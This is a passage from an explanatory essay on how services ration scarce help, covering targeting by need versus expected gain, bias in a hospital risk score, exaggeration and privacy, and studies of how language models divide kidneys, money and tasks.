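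The finding that a planner should use both predictions is more robust. Even with an α of 0.015, a planner free to choose any households would give 64% of the transfers to households outside the poorest half by consumption. The choice of model also matters. An ordinary regression predicted that the group selected with it would gain 816 dollars each, but they gained 354. A charity relying on such a model can wrongly conclude that it has found people who are both very poor and likely to gain a great deal.

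Haushofer and colleagues warn that favouring the households that would gain most could deepen inequality, because groups that face discrimination may be least able to make use of a grant. They suggest giving those groups a different kind of help. Likewise, Cal may gain only 0.2 points from more computing but a great deal from a human adviser.

### Gains are harder to estimate than need

Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, looked for the same pattern in five other trials, which covered grants to very poor families in India, job training, smaller school classes, acupuncture for headaches, and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of the trials, people at higher risk gained somewhat more on average, but people with the same risk gained very different amounts.

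When the models could predict gains accurately, choosing people by gain did much better than choosing them by risk. This usually held even when the data were biased or the planner gave extra weight to people at high risk. But Sharma and Wilder achieved that accuracy by giving the models part of the outcome data in advance. The information most of the trials actually collected was not good enough to predict gains that accurately. An advice line, which may have three sentences from a tenant and never learn what happened next, would probably do worse.

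Ranking people by need is a reasonable fallback, but it can fail completely to identify who would gain most. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a model for unemployment services that was better than earlier ones at predicting how long people would claim benefits, but its predictions were generally unrelated to how much the services helped. The paper notes that there can still be strong moral reasons to rank people by need.

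To learn who gains, a service has to compare people who got help with similar people who did not. That is uncomfortable if it means refusing help to somebody in serious trouble. Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, propose a compromise in which everybody has some chance of getting help, and people in greater need have a higher chance. If everybody's chance is *p*, the uncertainty about the average gain is roughly proportional to:

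1 ÷ *p* + 1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

The result is 4 when *p* is 50%, 6.25 when it is 80%, and about 21 when it is 95%. A service that helps 80% of people therefore needs about 1.6 times as many cases to yield the same amount of information as one that helps 50%, and a service that helps 95% needs more than five times as many. Data from a service that helps everyone in a group cannot show what would have happened to them without help. Wilder and Welle's program sets each person's chance of getting help to keep the uncertainty low, while staying within a budget and meeting a minimum level of need served.

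The method was tested on records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, covering 9,213 people eligible for housing help and 76,052 people released from jail. It often achieved 90% of the best possible targeting of need with less than twice as many people as a standard trial would require. The effects of the help were simulated, so the test shows how quickly a county could learn, not whether its programmes work. The method is designed mainly to find the average gain, and finding out which people gain most takes more data.

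*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a trial aimed at that second problem. A mental health centre offered extra outreach to people at several levels of predicted risk, not just the highest, and compared them with a group that got the usual services.

An assistant could do something similar with near-ties, where a lottery is easiest to defend. If 200 tenants have about equally serious problems and there is time to double-check only 100 answers, the service could draw names to decide whose answers to double-check, then ask all 200 tenants a month later what happened. It should never withhold help in an emergency for an experiment.

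### A hospital score that predicted cost

Need can also be hard to measure, and a convenient substitute can mislead. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examines a well-known case, a commercial score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the following year, and hospitals treated a high predicted cost as a sign of poor health.

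The score predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. Patients with the top 3% of scores were referred automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

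They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the manufacturer's parent company, demanding that it stop using the score unless it could show the score did not discriminate. A federal rule issued in 2024 required health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination from such tools.

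An AI assistant could repeat the mistake with its own records if it treated long conversations or frequent messages as signs of need, because it would then favour people with time, confidence and a good internet connection. The simplest safeguard is to check the score against a direct measure of the problem, separately for each group, as Obermeyer's team did. But even their corrected score ranked patients by need and did not estimate how much the extra care would help each of them.

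### Which mothers get a call

ARMMAN's SAHELI system, by contrast, ranks mothers by expected gain, measured by whether they keep listening to its health messages. In a follow-up to its first trial, Verma and colleagues randomly split 9,000 mothers into three equal groups. One group got no live calls, while staff called 300 mothers a week in each of the other two for six weeks. The older version of the system, trained to predict each mother's listening as accurately as possible, cut the loss of engagement by 10%. A version trained directly to produce a good list of calls cut it by 31%. Apparently, a model can predict listening less accurately and still produce a better list, if its errors are about mothers whose places on the list would have been the same anyway.

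Listening is only a substitute for health, so a third study asked mothers what they did after giving birth. It compared mothers who got a call with similar mothers whom the system would have chosen but nobody called:

| | No call | Call | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium pills | 24% | 31% | 0.04 |
| Still taking iron pills | 23% | 28% | 0.10 |
| Knew the baby's birth weight | 77% | 84% | 0.01 |

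The paper reports the result for iron as significant, but it misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Interviewers completed the survey with only about half of the mothers they tried to reach, and they asked about many topics, so one or two of these results could be luck. Still, the calls probably did some good. The study cannot show whether calling the poorest mothers would have done more, because the system had picked everyone in the comparison.

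*IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024) explains that ARMMAN doesn't call mothers who already listen often, which left 2,127 of the 7,668 mothers in one dataset eligible for calls. That exclusion is sensible, but it is more troubling if a mother gets no call because the system expects her not to respond. She may have stopped listening because she shares a phone or has no reliable signal.

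The same paper tests a version in which a manager of the call service reviews which groups of mothers have been getting calls and gives feedback. The program then works out how much weight to give each mother's engagement so that the call list matches what the manager wants. With 71 calls a week, staff could reach at most a third of the 2,127 mothers in ten weeks. The revised plan spread the chances of a call much more evenly and left only seven mothers with no chance. Whether the plan favours the poorest depends on what the manager asks for.

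Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023) built fairness into the formula in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*. One version raised the result for the worst-off group first, and another maximised the product of the groups' results. In simulations, both could make results several times more equal between groups without drastically reducing the total. Nobody seems to have run a field trial of ARMMAN's calls comparing such a version with the original, but it would be well worth doing.

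### What a conversation reveals

ARMMAN records each mother's income, education and phone ownership when she registers. A general assistant may have only what a user types. If Cal writes that bailiffs are coming tomorrow, the assistant can identify the problem and how soon it must act, but it can't tell whether Cal has savings or a sister with a spare room. It can therefore judge how serious the present problem is much better than how badly off Cal is in general.

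A system can sometimes estimate how much each person would gain, too. A tenant with two days left to appeal has more to gain from a fast answer than one whose deadline passed last month. If two quick drafts of an answer conflict on the law, more checking will probably help.

Even a fairly accurate label produces many errors when emergencies are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are emergencies, and the assistant catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the rest:

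flagged messages = 45 real emergencies + 95 false alarms = 140

About two-thirds of the flagged messages are false alarms, and five emergencies are still in the ordinary queue. If the four human advisers have to read all 140 flagged messages, they will have little time for anything else. A follow-up question, such as "What date is on the letter?", could remove most of the false alarms with almost no effort. To find the missed emergencies, the service could have an adviser read a few random messages from the ordinary queue each day and let anyone report that their situation has become urgent.

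Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, give a more general reason to look at more people instead of perfecting the first guess. Suppose a service wants to find the worst-off fifth of its users, and its model explains 20% of the variation in how people fare, which is typical of current systems. In their simplest model, the results are:

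| | Share of the worst-off found |
|---|---|
| Look closely at 20% of users | 41% |
| Look closely at 30% of users | 54% |
| Look at 20%, but explain 30% of the variation | 46% |

The extra capacity helps find more than twice as many additional people as the better model does. Data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers showed the same general pattern. Better prediction helps more when a model explains almost nothing or almost everything, and cost also matters. For an assistant, though, looking closer may only take two more questions.

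Errors will also fall more heavily on some people. A tenant who apologises for bothering anyone may sound less desperate than a confident writer with a smaller problem. The operator should measure missed emergencies separately by language and by type of problem, because a good average could hide a bad result for one group.

### Exaggeration

When urgent cases move up the queue, people have a reason to exaggerate, and those who are honest or too embarrassed to complain end up last. People can exaggerate without lying outright. Doctors responded to the same kind of incentive when they put more heart patients on pumps after the rules changed.

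A simple calculation shows when exaggeration pays:

value of priority > chance of a check × penalty if caught

If a place at the front is worth 10 points to a user and the service checks one claim in five, the penalty for a false claim must exceed 50 points to deter a purely selfish person. A charity could hardly impose that on somebody in a panic about rent, and the threat might frighten away honest people.

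Facts that are hard to invent are a better basis for priority than people's own ratings of urgency. Anyone can say their problem is very urgent, but a photograph of a court letter shows a date and a case number. Some of the worst-off people, however, have lost their papers or fled a violent home without them. The assistant could act on an unsupported claim straight away when helping takes little effort, such as giving emergency phone numbers and the steps to take that night. It could then ask for evidence before using an hour of an adviser's time, and let a human waive the requirement.

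An operator can also give every user a correct basic answer quickly, so that people gain less by exaggerating to jump the queue. The tokens that Elokda and colleagues propose would also help discourage exaggeration by people who return often.

### The privacy cost of inferring poverty

An assistant could try to guess who is poor from spelling, location, type of phone or hints in old conversations. *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata* (Blumenstock et al., 2015) showed that records of calls and texts could predict the wealth of individual phone users in Rwanda, with a correlation of about 0.68 between predicted and actual wealth. Such predictions can help direct aid, but they are still wrong about many individuals.

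People may not want a system to guess how badly off they are. Somebody who asks for help with a parking fine hasn't agreed to be classified as poor, and would have no way to correct a mistake. A company that holds the classification could also use it to sell expensive loans. European data protection law gives special protection to information about health and ethnic origin, but not to information about poverty.

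ARMMAN's practice is more open, since it relies on what mothers say when they register. *Context in Public Health for Underserved Communities* (2024) reports that ARMMAN uses education, income and phone ownership to define risk. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) reports that ARMMAN does not collect caste or religion, so the team tested fairness by income and education instead. Leaving these out protects mothers from misuse of very sensitive information, but nobody can then check directly whether mothers from lower castes get fewer calls.

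For most requests, an assistant can rank people by how serious their problem is, without considering their wealth. An eviction is serious for almost anybody. Where income matters, as it does for free legal help, the assistant can ask about it, explain why, and accept a refusal without moving the person down the queue. It can delete the answer once the case is over. To check whether poorer users get worse service, the operator can survey volunteers and keep their answers separate from the system that ranks requests.

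### People who never ask

Ranking messages can't help people who never send one. Most patients referred for a kidney transplant never reach the waiting list, and people who need an advice line may drop out even earlier, before they make contact. They may have no internet access, distrust the organisation, or not know that an adviser could help with a letter they've received. The service can't see this in its own figures, which include only people who got in touch.

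An operator can look for people who need help but aren't asking for it by comparing its users with outside records. If one district has a tenth of the city's evictions but sends only a fiftieth of the messages, people there are probably going without help. The operator can then put an adviser in a local clinic, take phone calls, or knock on doors.

*Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) estimates the risk of eviction for properties in and around St. Louis. It finds that, for the same amount of travel, canvassers would be expected to prevent more evictions by visiting high-risk properties than by working through whole neighbourhoods. The comparison assumes that a visit reduces the risk of eviction by a given amount, so it cannot show how much visits help, or whom. A charity could find out by choosing at random which properties to visit first, then comparing their eviction rates with those of the properties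 still waiting.

Outreach also takes time from the tenants already in the queue, because advisers can't answer messages while they knock on doors. Only the tenants in the queue are in a position to complain about this tradeoff. If the operator measures only how quickly it answers messages, outreach will always look like a waste of time. The operator therefore has to set aside some adviser hours for outreach in advance and judge those hours by what happens to the people it finds.

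## If left to its own judgement, how does a language model divide scarce help?

Suppose the charity tells its assistant to refer cases to an adviser "where appropriate", without further guidance. With four advisers and 1,000 messages, the model has to ration the advisers' time, and will do so according to whatever preferences it acquired in training. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) formally describes an assistant with many users and gives each user a priority weight that somebody has to specify from outside, which the charity has not done.

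Researchers have asked language models to divide hypothetical kidneys, money and work, but have not found a single default approach. Depending on the experiment, models favored drawing lots, gave most of the work to a few recipients, or chose equal shares.

### One kidney and two patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models from 2024 and 2025 with people who had answered the same questions. Each question described two patients and asked which should get the only kidney. When the patients differed in only one way, the models mostly favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, as most people did. Most people also favoured patients with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku chose those with fewer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent.

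The differences were larger when the patients' advantages conflicted. In 28 comparisons, patients were young or old, light or heavy drinkers, and either healthy apart from their kidneys or in remission from skin cancer. The 289 people usually put age first but made exceptions, for example when the younger patient drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. No finite equity weight can reproduce a rule like that, because a large enough advantage on the other side would outweigh it.

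In another set of cases that had divided human respondents, the models favoured efficiency more than people did, giving more weight to the years of life a patient would gain and less to time on the waiting list.

The models also answered far more uniformly than people did. On average, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority, while a model departed from its own usual answer only 0.2% to 6.2% of the time. Some of this difference is expected, since many different people should vary more than one model asked repeatedly. But a charity would probably use one model for everybody, so that model's bias would affect every client in the same way. With a hundred advisers who have different biases, a client whom one of them undervalues may do better with another.

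Most models hardly ever chose to flip a coin when given that option, and rewording the option as "I need more information" made little difference.

Training models on human decisions made them better at predicting which patient a person would choose, but helped much less with predicting when the person would flip a coin instead. Dickerson and colleagues trained four small open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The best of them then predicted 77% of the same people's further decisions, up from 58%. A simple decision tree predicted 78%, and an operator can read the tree to see why it chose one patient over another. The trained models did start to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

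### People are unsure too

People's choices are unstable, so it isn't obvious that a model should match them. Boerstler and colleagues asked people about the same kidney allocation cases at different times, and many changed their answers, especially on the cases they found hard.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about which of two patients to help. In one case, Patient A had a dependant and had waited longer, but would gain 10 years of life, while Patient B would gain 20. Twelve of the 20 chose A. Four people changed an opinion during the interviews, and six lacked confidence in their decisions. One participant said that a patient's working hours should not matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life.

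Many computer models of moral choice score each patient by adding up weighted points, as the composite allocation score does. Half of the participants treated some features in ways that such a total does not capture. One thought that leaving two children without a parent was no worse than leaving one. Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar.

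An operator doesn't have to copy how people reason, and NICE's severity weights don't copy it. But these interviews are a good reason not to train a model on one round of quick answers and then say its choices are what the public wants.

### Drawing lots

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested whether models act on their own judgements of blame. It covered 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. In each case, Patient B had harmed their own health, for example by smoking or drinking heavily, and Patient A had no such history. On average, the models rated B's responsibility for this behaviour at 4.43 out of 5, close to the human figure of 4.42.

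But they would not let blame decide who got the kidney. When the choices were Patient A, Patient B or a random draw, 67.6% of people chose A. Models with extended reasoning chose A only 9.4% of the time, and those without it 24.7%. Nearly all the rest of their answers were for a random draw. The models also rated a decision based on B's behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9. (The "consequence" in the title is the patient's. The models had nothing at stake in either question.)

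The preference for chance that Hosseini and colleagues found seems to clash with the finding that models rarely flip a coin. The preference remained when they reran their question with the words "flip a coin", so the wording doesn't explain the difference. They attribute it to their two patients being identical except for past behaviour that made no medical difference to the transplant. That is plausible, though the two papers also tested different models.

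If the patients are equally ill and would gain equally, maximising the total benefit, Atkinson's formula (for any ε) and maximin all produce a tie. The patients differ only in blame, and US kidney rules don't award points for blamelessness either, so a lottery is a reasonable answer. That answer suggests that an assistant might not penalise a tenant who had ignored three letters from the landlord, but it doesn't show how the assistant would weigh a larger gain against a worse starting point.

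One result does bear on whether models consider how much each patient would gain. In a version about hip replacements, smoking made recovery from surgery harder but had not caused the illness. Claude Haiku without extended reasoning chose the non-smoker in 85% of those trials, though it had chosen a random draw in every kidney trial. Most models' choices changed much less.

A model that chooses the words "decide randomly" may also fail to give two people an equal chance. Dickerson and colleagues cite several studies in which models failed to randomise their moves in simple games, so an operator who wants a lottery should use ordinary software to draw the names.

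### Equal division or priority to need

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models 208 cases about rare diseases. Each case ended with two defensible actions, each favouring one of four principles of medical ethics: helping the patient, avoiding harm, respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), or justice. The models saw only the case and replied with a single letter. When justice was one of the options, they chose it 57% to 70% of the time, more often than any other principle.

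Zhao and colleagues divided justice into four kinds and found that the models' choices mostly fell under equal distribution, and less often under priority to need. They worry that models may overlook how ill a patient is. The definitions make this finding less clear, though, because an action counted as "equality" if it reflected doubt about whether a very expensive therapy, costing perhaps $2 million a year, justified using so much of a limited budget. A utilitarian could share that doubt, which is close to what health economists call opportunity cost. The reported comparisons also set justice against the other principles rather than equal distribution against need, so they don't show which of those two a model would choose if it had to.

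The choices varied a good deal with who was making the decision in the case. For three GPT models, the odds of choosing the patient's autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was. But the individuals and committees were deciding different cases. Of the 357 answers to cases that offered justice as an option, 324 were about committees. Some of the apparent deference to authority may therefore come from how GPT-4.1 wrote the cases. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested people on the cases, so there is no human figure for comparison.

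### Money, tasks and housing

Outside medicine, the form of the question can matter even more. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 to find the fairest way to divide goods among people who valued them differently. One problem had three goods and 5 units of money:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 30 | 25 |
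| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person gets the good with their own number and the second person also gets the money, everybody ends up with 45, for a total of 135. The largest possible total is 140, but reaching it would leave the first person with no goods. In the original human study, 55% of people proposed the equal division. GPT-4o proposed it 8% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never did.

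Yet when the researchers listed the possible divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o chose the equal one more than 60% of the time. It apparently favored equal divisions but often failed to find them without the list. The models tended to hand out goods one at a time to whoever valued each most, which rarely leads to equal results. An operator who saw only the first test would probably conclude that GPT-4o gave little weight to equality.

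Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, gave 20 models a longer job. Each handed out tasks over about 100 rounds to 12 smaller language models of varying ability. Getting a task counted as a benefit to the recipient, and a correct answer counted towards the group's output. The equality score is 1 if every recipient gets the same number of tasks, and efficiency is output relative to cost:

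| Who assigns the tasks | Equality | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had fewest | 0.96 | 38.9 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.64 | 47.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.42 | 44.3 |
| Rule: best performers so far | 0.25 | 122.2 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean strongly utilitarian. Every model did produce less equal results than random choice, but the models were also not very good at producing a large total. GPT-5's total was only slightly higher than that of a rule that picked whoever had had the fewest tasks, and its results were less than half as equal. Some of the strongest models relied too much on the recipients' initial ratings and too little on their results. The models were also shown only the three latest rounds, whereas the simple rules used running totals. Much of the inequality may therefore come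 from losing track of earlier rounds rather than from a preference for efficiency.

The models divided help even less equally when they had to explain each choice in a single sentence. DeepSeek-V3's equality score, for example, fell from 0.59 to 0.45. A service that shortens its model's reasoning at busy times could therefore change who gets help without anyone deciding to. Promising the models a reward for equality, or threatening a penalty for inequality, raised their equality scores by 0.08 on average and made them less efficient.

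*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the work of an advice line, using real assessments of homeless households in St. Louis. Models compared households two at a time, and a program combined the results into a ranking. The rankings differed between models, between runs of the same model, and from the official vulnerability scores. The rankings also predicted caseworkers' actual decisions less well than those scores did. Disagreeing with the official scores isn't necessarily a mistake, because they have well-known faults, but a ranking that changes when the same model runs again on the same households is much harder to defend.

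In a separate test with ten pairs of households, the models' choices broadly resembled those of ordinary people. A few sensible-looking answers about pairs are therefore weak evidence that a model can rank a whole queue.

### Stronger models

More capable models have not matched people's answers to these questions more closely. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told each model that it was one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure, and asked whether its share was acceptable or it wanted to swap. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in any of these experiments, gave the same answer as the matching human participant 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4, a much smaller and older model. The models generally set a stricter standard for a fair share than people did, and almost never accepted a swap that would help another pirate but leave them worse off.

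That experiment tests how a model judges its own share, which may have little to do with how it divides help among others. None of these experiments tested GPT-6, and none involved a queue of support tickets or a limited number of tutoring hours.

### From hypothetical choices to a working service

These results show that a menu of options or a limit on reasoning can change how a language model divides help. It is therefore reasonable to treat an operator's instructions as part of the rule for dividing help, even when they never mention priority. The results don't justify calling language models in general utilitarian or egalitarian.

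These experiments don't give a reliable ε, because none of them systematically varied how badly off people were and how much they would gain. An operator could estimate ε with the method from the public surveys. The operator would keep Ben at level 70 with a gain of 1.6 and Ana at level 40, then lower Ana's gain step by step until the model switches to Ben. If it switches at 0.8, Ana's points count twice as much as Ben's, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.24. If the figure changes a lot when the operator rewords the question or swaps the order of the names, the model has no stable weight.

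Even a stable answer would describe only what the model chooses when it sees Ana and Ben side by side. A working assistant usually sees one conversation at a time, so it decides whether to check an answer again or refer a tenant without knowing who else is waiting. Even a model that always chose the worst-off person in a test could refer everyone who sounds distressed and fill the four advisers' schedules by ten in the morning. A tenant who writes at noon would then get nobody, however serious the case.

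An operator has to look at what an assistant did to find out how it divides its effort. The service's records can show how much computing and how many checks and referrals each kind of case received. The operator can also replay a past Monday's messages in a different order, or with the same problems described in weaker English, and see whether different people are referred to the advisers.

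## Would weights like those in health care work in an assistant?

Weights about as large as NICE's could work in an assistant, but only after its operator builds a scale of benefit to apply them to. The high values of ε from public surveys would not work, because they only make sense on the scale that each survey used.

Even NICE limits where it applies its weights. According to Wailoo's guide, committees use the severity modifier mainly in standard appraisals of new treatments, not for highly specialised treatments for very rare diseases, and normally not for diagnostic tests. Gentilini, Hawksworth and colleagues, in *From Health Technology Assessment to Clinical Guidelines*, examine whether NICE could extend the modifier to its clinical guidelines, which are much closer to drug appraisals than an advice line is.

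### A scale for benefit

NICE can multiply QALYs because researchers have spent decades asking people how they value different states of health. Advice services have no comparable unit. Satisfaction ratings are easy to collect, but a tenant can be satisfied with a wrong answer. Counting correct answers is better, but it leaves out how much each answer matters. Rosenfeld and Xu give the example of a school that trains a model to choose students for extra help before a graduation exam. The model selects students who are likely to pass with help, but it doesn't account for how much each would benefit from passing.

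A more useful scale for an advice line would measure harm avoided. Advisers could agree, for example, that losing a home counts as 50 points and paying an unfair parking fine as 1. The gain from helping somebody is then:

expected gain = harm at stake × reduction in its probability

If an eviction counts as 50 points and a parking fine as 1, a call that lowers a tenant's risk of eviction by 30 percentage points gains 15 points, and help that is certain to cancel the fine gains 1. Advisers will disagree about whether an eviction should count as 50 points or 80, but choosing the wrong one would be a much smaller mistake than counting an eviction the same as a parking fine.

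### Measuring the shortfall

Suppose everybody could expect a level of 100 if nothing were wrong. Ben's proportional shortfall is then 30%, Ana's is 60% and Cal's is 80%. The operator has to set its own cut-offs, because NICE gives no extra weight below 85%. If the operator copied NICE's cut-offs, nobody would get extra weight, and Ben would get the spare unit of effort.

The assistant also has to decide what to compare people with. Suppose Ana was at 80 before her present problems and Cal was at 30 before his. Ana has since lost 40 points, or half, and Cal has lost 10, or a third. Ana has the larger shortfall, but Cal still has the lower level. The shortfall measures how serious a person's problem is, and the level measures how badly off they are in general.

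NICE calculates shortfall for the average patient with a condition, not for each individual. An operator could likewise set one weight for each type of case, such as any eviction hearing within a week. The assistant would then need only a date and a document, and users would have less opportunity to exaggerate. Wailoo recommends that NICE record every shortfall its committees accept, so that they treat similar cases consistently. An advice service could easily keep such a record too.

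NICE's treatment of carers would transfer badly. NICE leaves carers' quality of life out of the severity calculation and doesn't apply the extra weight to benefits for carers. If an advice line left out family members in the same way, it would treat the eviction of a parent with three children like the eviction of somebody living alone.

### The size of the weight

If Ana's case has a weight of 1.2, her gain of 1.0 counts as 1.2, and Ben still comes first with 1.6. A weight of 1.7 puts her ahead by only 0.1. Ben would come first again if her true gain were 0.94, and no assistant can estimate gains that precisely.

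The table compares several figures that an operator might borrow. Ben's weighted gain is 1.6 throughout.

| Borrowed figure | Ana's weighted gain | Cal's weighted gain | Who gets the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE's weight of 1.2, for Ana and Cal | 1.2 | 0.24 | Ben |
| NICE's weight of 1.7, for Ana and Cal | 1.7 | 0.34 | Ana |
| ε of 9.1 from the American survey | 160 | 18,000 | Cal |
| The same survey's weight of 7.2, for Cal | 2.4 | 1.4 | Ana |

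The ε of 9.1 comes from the survey by Shimamoto and colleagues, which compared groups with fairly similar lifetime health. Ben's level is 3.5 times Cal's, so the same ε gives Cal about 90,000 times Ben's weight. Cal would come first even with a gain of 0.002 points. An operator who used this ε would in effect be adopting maximin, which very few of the survey's respondents chose.

Kolm's formula, which uses absolute gaps, doesn't solve the problem. With the survey's parameter value of 0.13, it gives Cal about 665 times Ben's weight, because it treats a gap of 50 points on an invented scale like a gap of 50 years of healthy life.

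Borrowing the final weight of 7.2 is less absurd than borrowing ε. The last row of the table gives Cal that weight, and Atkinson's formula then gives Ana a weight of 2.4. But this assumes that Cal's position relative to Ben's is like that of the poorest Americans relative to the richest, which nobody has tested. An operator would do better to ask people about the kinds of cases its own assistant handles.

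A cap on the weights also limits how much total benefit they can cost. If nobody has a weight below 1 and the operator always chooses the largest weighted total, then:

largest possible loss = 1 − 1 ÷ highest weight

The service can lose at most 41% of the largest possible total benefit if the highest weight is 1.7, and at most 86% if it is 7.2, however many people are waiting. These are worst cases and assume the estimates of gain are right. The guarantee is still much stronger than the limits Bertsimas and colleagues found for maximin and proportional fairness, which allow losses of more than 90% with 1,000 people.

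The cap keeps Cal behind Ben. Cal gains so little from the available help that overtaking Ben would require a weight above 8, which is more than any moderate weighting would give.

### A minimum for everyone

A guaranteed minimum can help people like Cal without giving them a large weight. On the advice line's Monday, 1,000 people need help and the service can give full care to 300. If a short, correct answer with the relevant deadline and a phone number takes a tenth as much effort as full care, the service can answer everybody and still give full care to 200 people. If the short answer takes three-tenths as much effort, answering everybody leaves no capacity for full care.

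The minimum may even raise the total benefit, because the first few minutes on a case often do the most good. Suppose a service can give full care to only 300 of 1,000 people, and a short answer provides 40% of the benefit of full care for 10% of the effort. Short answers for all 1,000 people would provide as much benefit as 400 cases of full care. The remaining effort could then upgrade about 222 people to full care, bringing the total benefit to the equivalent of 533 full-care cases, compared with 300 if the service gave only full care.

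Four advisers working seven hours each have about 100 seconds per person, so the assistant has to provide most of this minimum.

The minimum should guarantee correct answers as well as unlimited questions. When OpenAI lifted its limits on free text chats, it gave only Plus and Pro subscribers a new option with more reliable answers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers* (2026).

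### What other users lose

Cases take different amounts of effort, so an operator should compare weighted gains per minute:

priority = weight × expected gain ÷ effort required

If Ana's case took an adviser 30 minutes and Ben's took 15, Ben would come first even with Ana's weight at 1.7, because the adviser could use the other 15 minutes to help somebody else.

The operator also needs a figure for what an adviser's hour usually achieves, similar to NICE's threshold. Suppose an hour normally gains users 3 points in total. With a weight of 1.7, a severe case that takes an hour and gains 2 points counts as a gain of 3.4, so the service accepts it. Other users then lose 3 points so that one person can gain 2. The operator should publish that loss along with the weight.

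Changes in the average weight over time are a useful warning sign. NICE would investigate if the average weight across its decisions fell below 1.10 for two quarters in a row, according to papers for its *Board meeting*. An advice line should watch for rises as well. If the average weight of its cases climbs from 1.1 to 1.5, people's problems may have become more serious, but staff or users may also have learned which words move a case up the queue.

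### The request or the person

An operator can give extra weight to serious requests, as NICE does with severe diseases, or to disadvantaged people, which NICE does not allow. Suppose a well-paid solicitor faces eviction tomorrow and a low-paid cleaner has a parking fine. The extra weight goes to the solicitor if it depends on seriousness and to the cleaner if it depends on disadvantage.

| | Weight on the request | Weight on the person |
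|---|---|---|
| What the system needs to know | What is at stake and how soon | Income, health and circumstances |
| Where it can find out | The message, a letter, one or two questions | Records, or questions about private matters |
| What a wrong label affects | One request | Every request until somebody corrects it |
| Who may miss out | Poor people with many small problems | Better-off people in an emergency |

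Weighting the request is much easier and less intrusive. It also changes fewer decisions than one might expect, because measuring benefit by harm avoided already favours serious cases. Calling about the eviction gains 15 points and cancelling the fine gains 1, so the eviction comes first without any equity weight. The weight matters only when a serious case and a milder one offer similar gains, as Ana's and Ben's do.

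That leaves little help for a poor person with ten small problems, none of which counts as serious. Outreach in poor districts can help such people without classifying anyone. It will also reach some well-off people, but that seems a minor drawback compared with guessing each user's income.

### Ranked queues and reserved shares

Estimating everybody's gain may be too much work for a busy service, and sorting requests into a few groups is simpler. Moon and Guha compare two ways to divide places between groups. A ranked queue serves everyone in the top group before anyone in the next. When places run out partway through a group, everybody in that group has an equal chance. Reserved shares give each group a fixed part of the places. Moon and Guha call these shares "weights", but they do not multiply anyone's gain. Each person's chance is:

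chance = group's share × places ÷ people in the group (at most 1)

Suppose 100 emergencies, 100 serious cases and 100 routine questions are waiting, and the groups have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%:

| | Emergencies served | Serious cases served | Routine questions served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 places, ranked queue | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 150 places, reserved shares | 75 | 45 | 30 |
| 50 places, ranked queue | 50 | 0 | 0 |
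| 50 places, reserved shares | 25 | 15 | 10 |

With reserved shares, an emergency is 2.5 times as likely to get a place as a routine question, whether there are 150 places or 50. In the ranked queue, routine questions get no places in either case, and serious cases get none when there are only 50.

But with 50 places, reserved shares leave 75 emergencies without help while ten people get answers to routine questions. If helping with an emergency is worth 3 points, a serious case 2 and a routine question 1, reserved shares lose 14% of the total benefit with 150 places and 23% with 50. The loss is larger when help is scarcer, which is also when reserved shares do more to prevent whole groups from going without.

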